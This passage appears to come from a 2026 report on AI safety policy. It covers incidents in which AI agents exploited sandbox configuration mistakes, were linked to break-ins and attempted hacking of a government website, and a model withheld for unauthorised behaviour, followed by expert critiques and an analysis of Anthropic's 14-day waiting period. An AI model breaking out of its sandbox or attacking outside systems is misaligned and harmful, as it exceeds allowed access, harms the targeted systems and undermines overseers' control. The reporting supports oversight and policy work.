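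Anthropic later searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources that were off limits. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes but had not compromised outside systems. The search covered only internal tests, and the break-ins had happened elsewhere.

Comparing the number of incidents before and after August would be misleading, because companies and researchers often discovered them months late. In September, Google disclosed break-ins that had happened in May, and researchers announced evidence linking OpenAI's agents to another attack in May.

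Some problems still surfaced after the new safeguards. In late September, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra is also ambiguous evidence. The model still showed unauthorised behaviour after a summer of extra safety work, but OpenAI recognised the problem and held the model back. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and had agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators.

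Outside experts mostly approve of the changes but consider them insufficient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses were "a good first step", but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry woefully inadequate. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and Lifland and Mowshowitz were already critical of the pace of development.

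Capabilities were also advancing faster. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches puts the range at 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful. If more capable systems are harder to keep safe, a developer improving its models twice as fast needs to speed up its safety work too. Otherwise, the extra staff and compute may only make it fall behind more slowly.

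Anthropic's new waiting period is meant to address this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for capability research, but may use it for safety and security work once the model is cleared for internal use. Safety researchers can therefore use the new model before capability researchers do, an advantage that a general tax on compute wouldn't give them. However, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company checks whether it follows the rule.

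Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants Congress to require, delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because capability researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two". At roughly two days of delay for each day of waiting, one extra year would require a wait of about six months after every new AI model.
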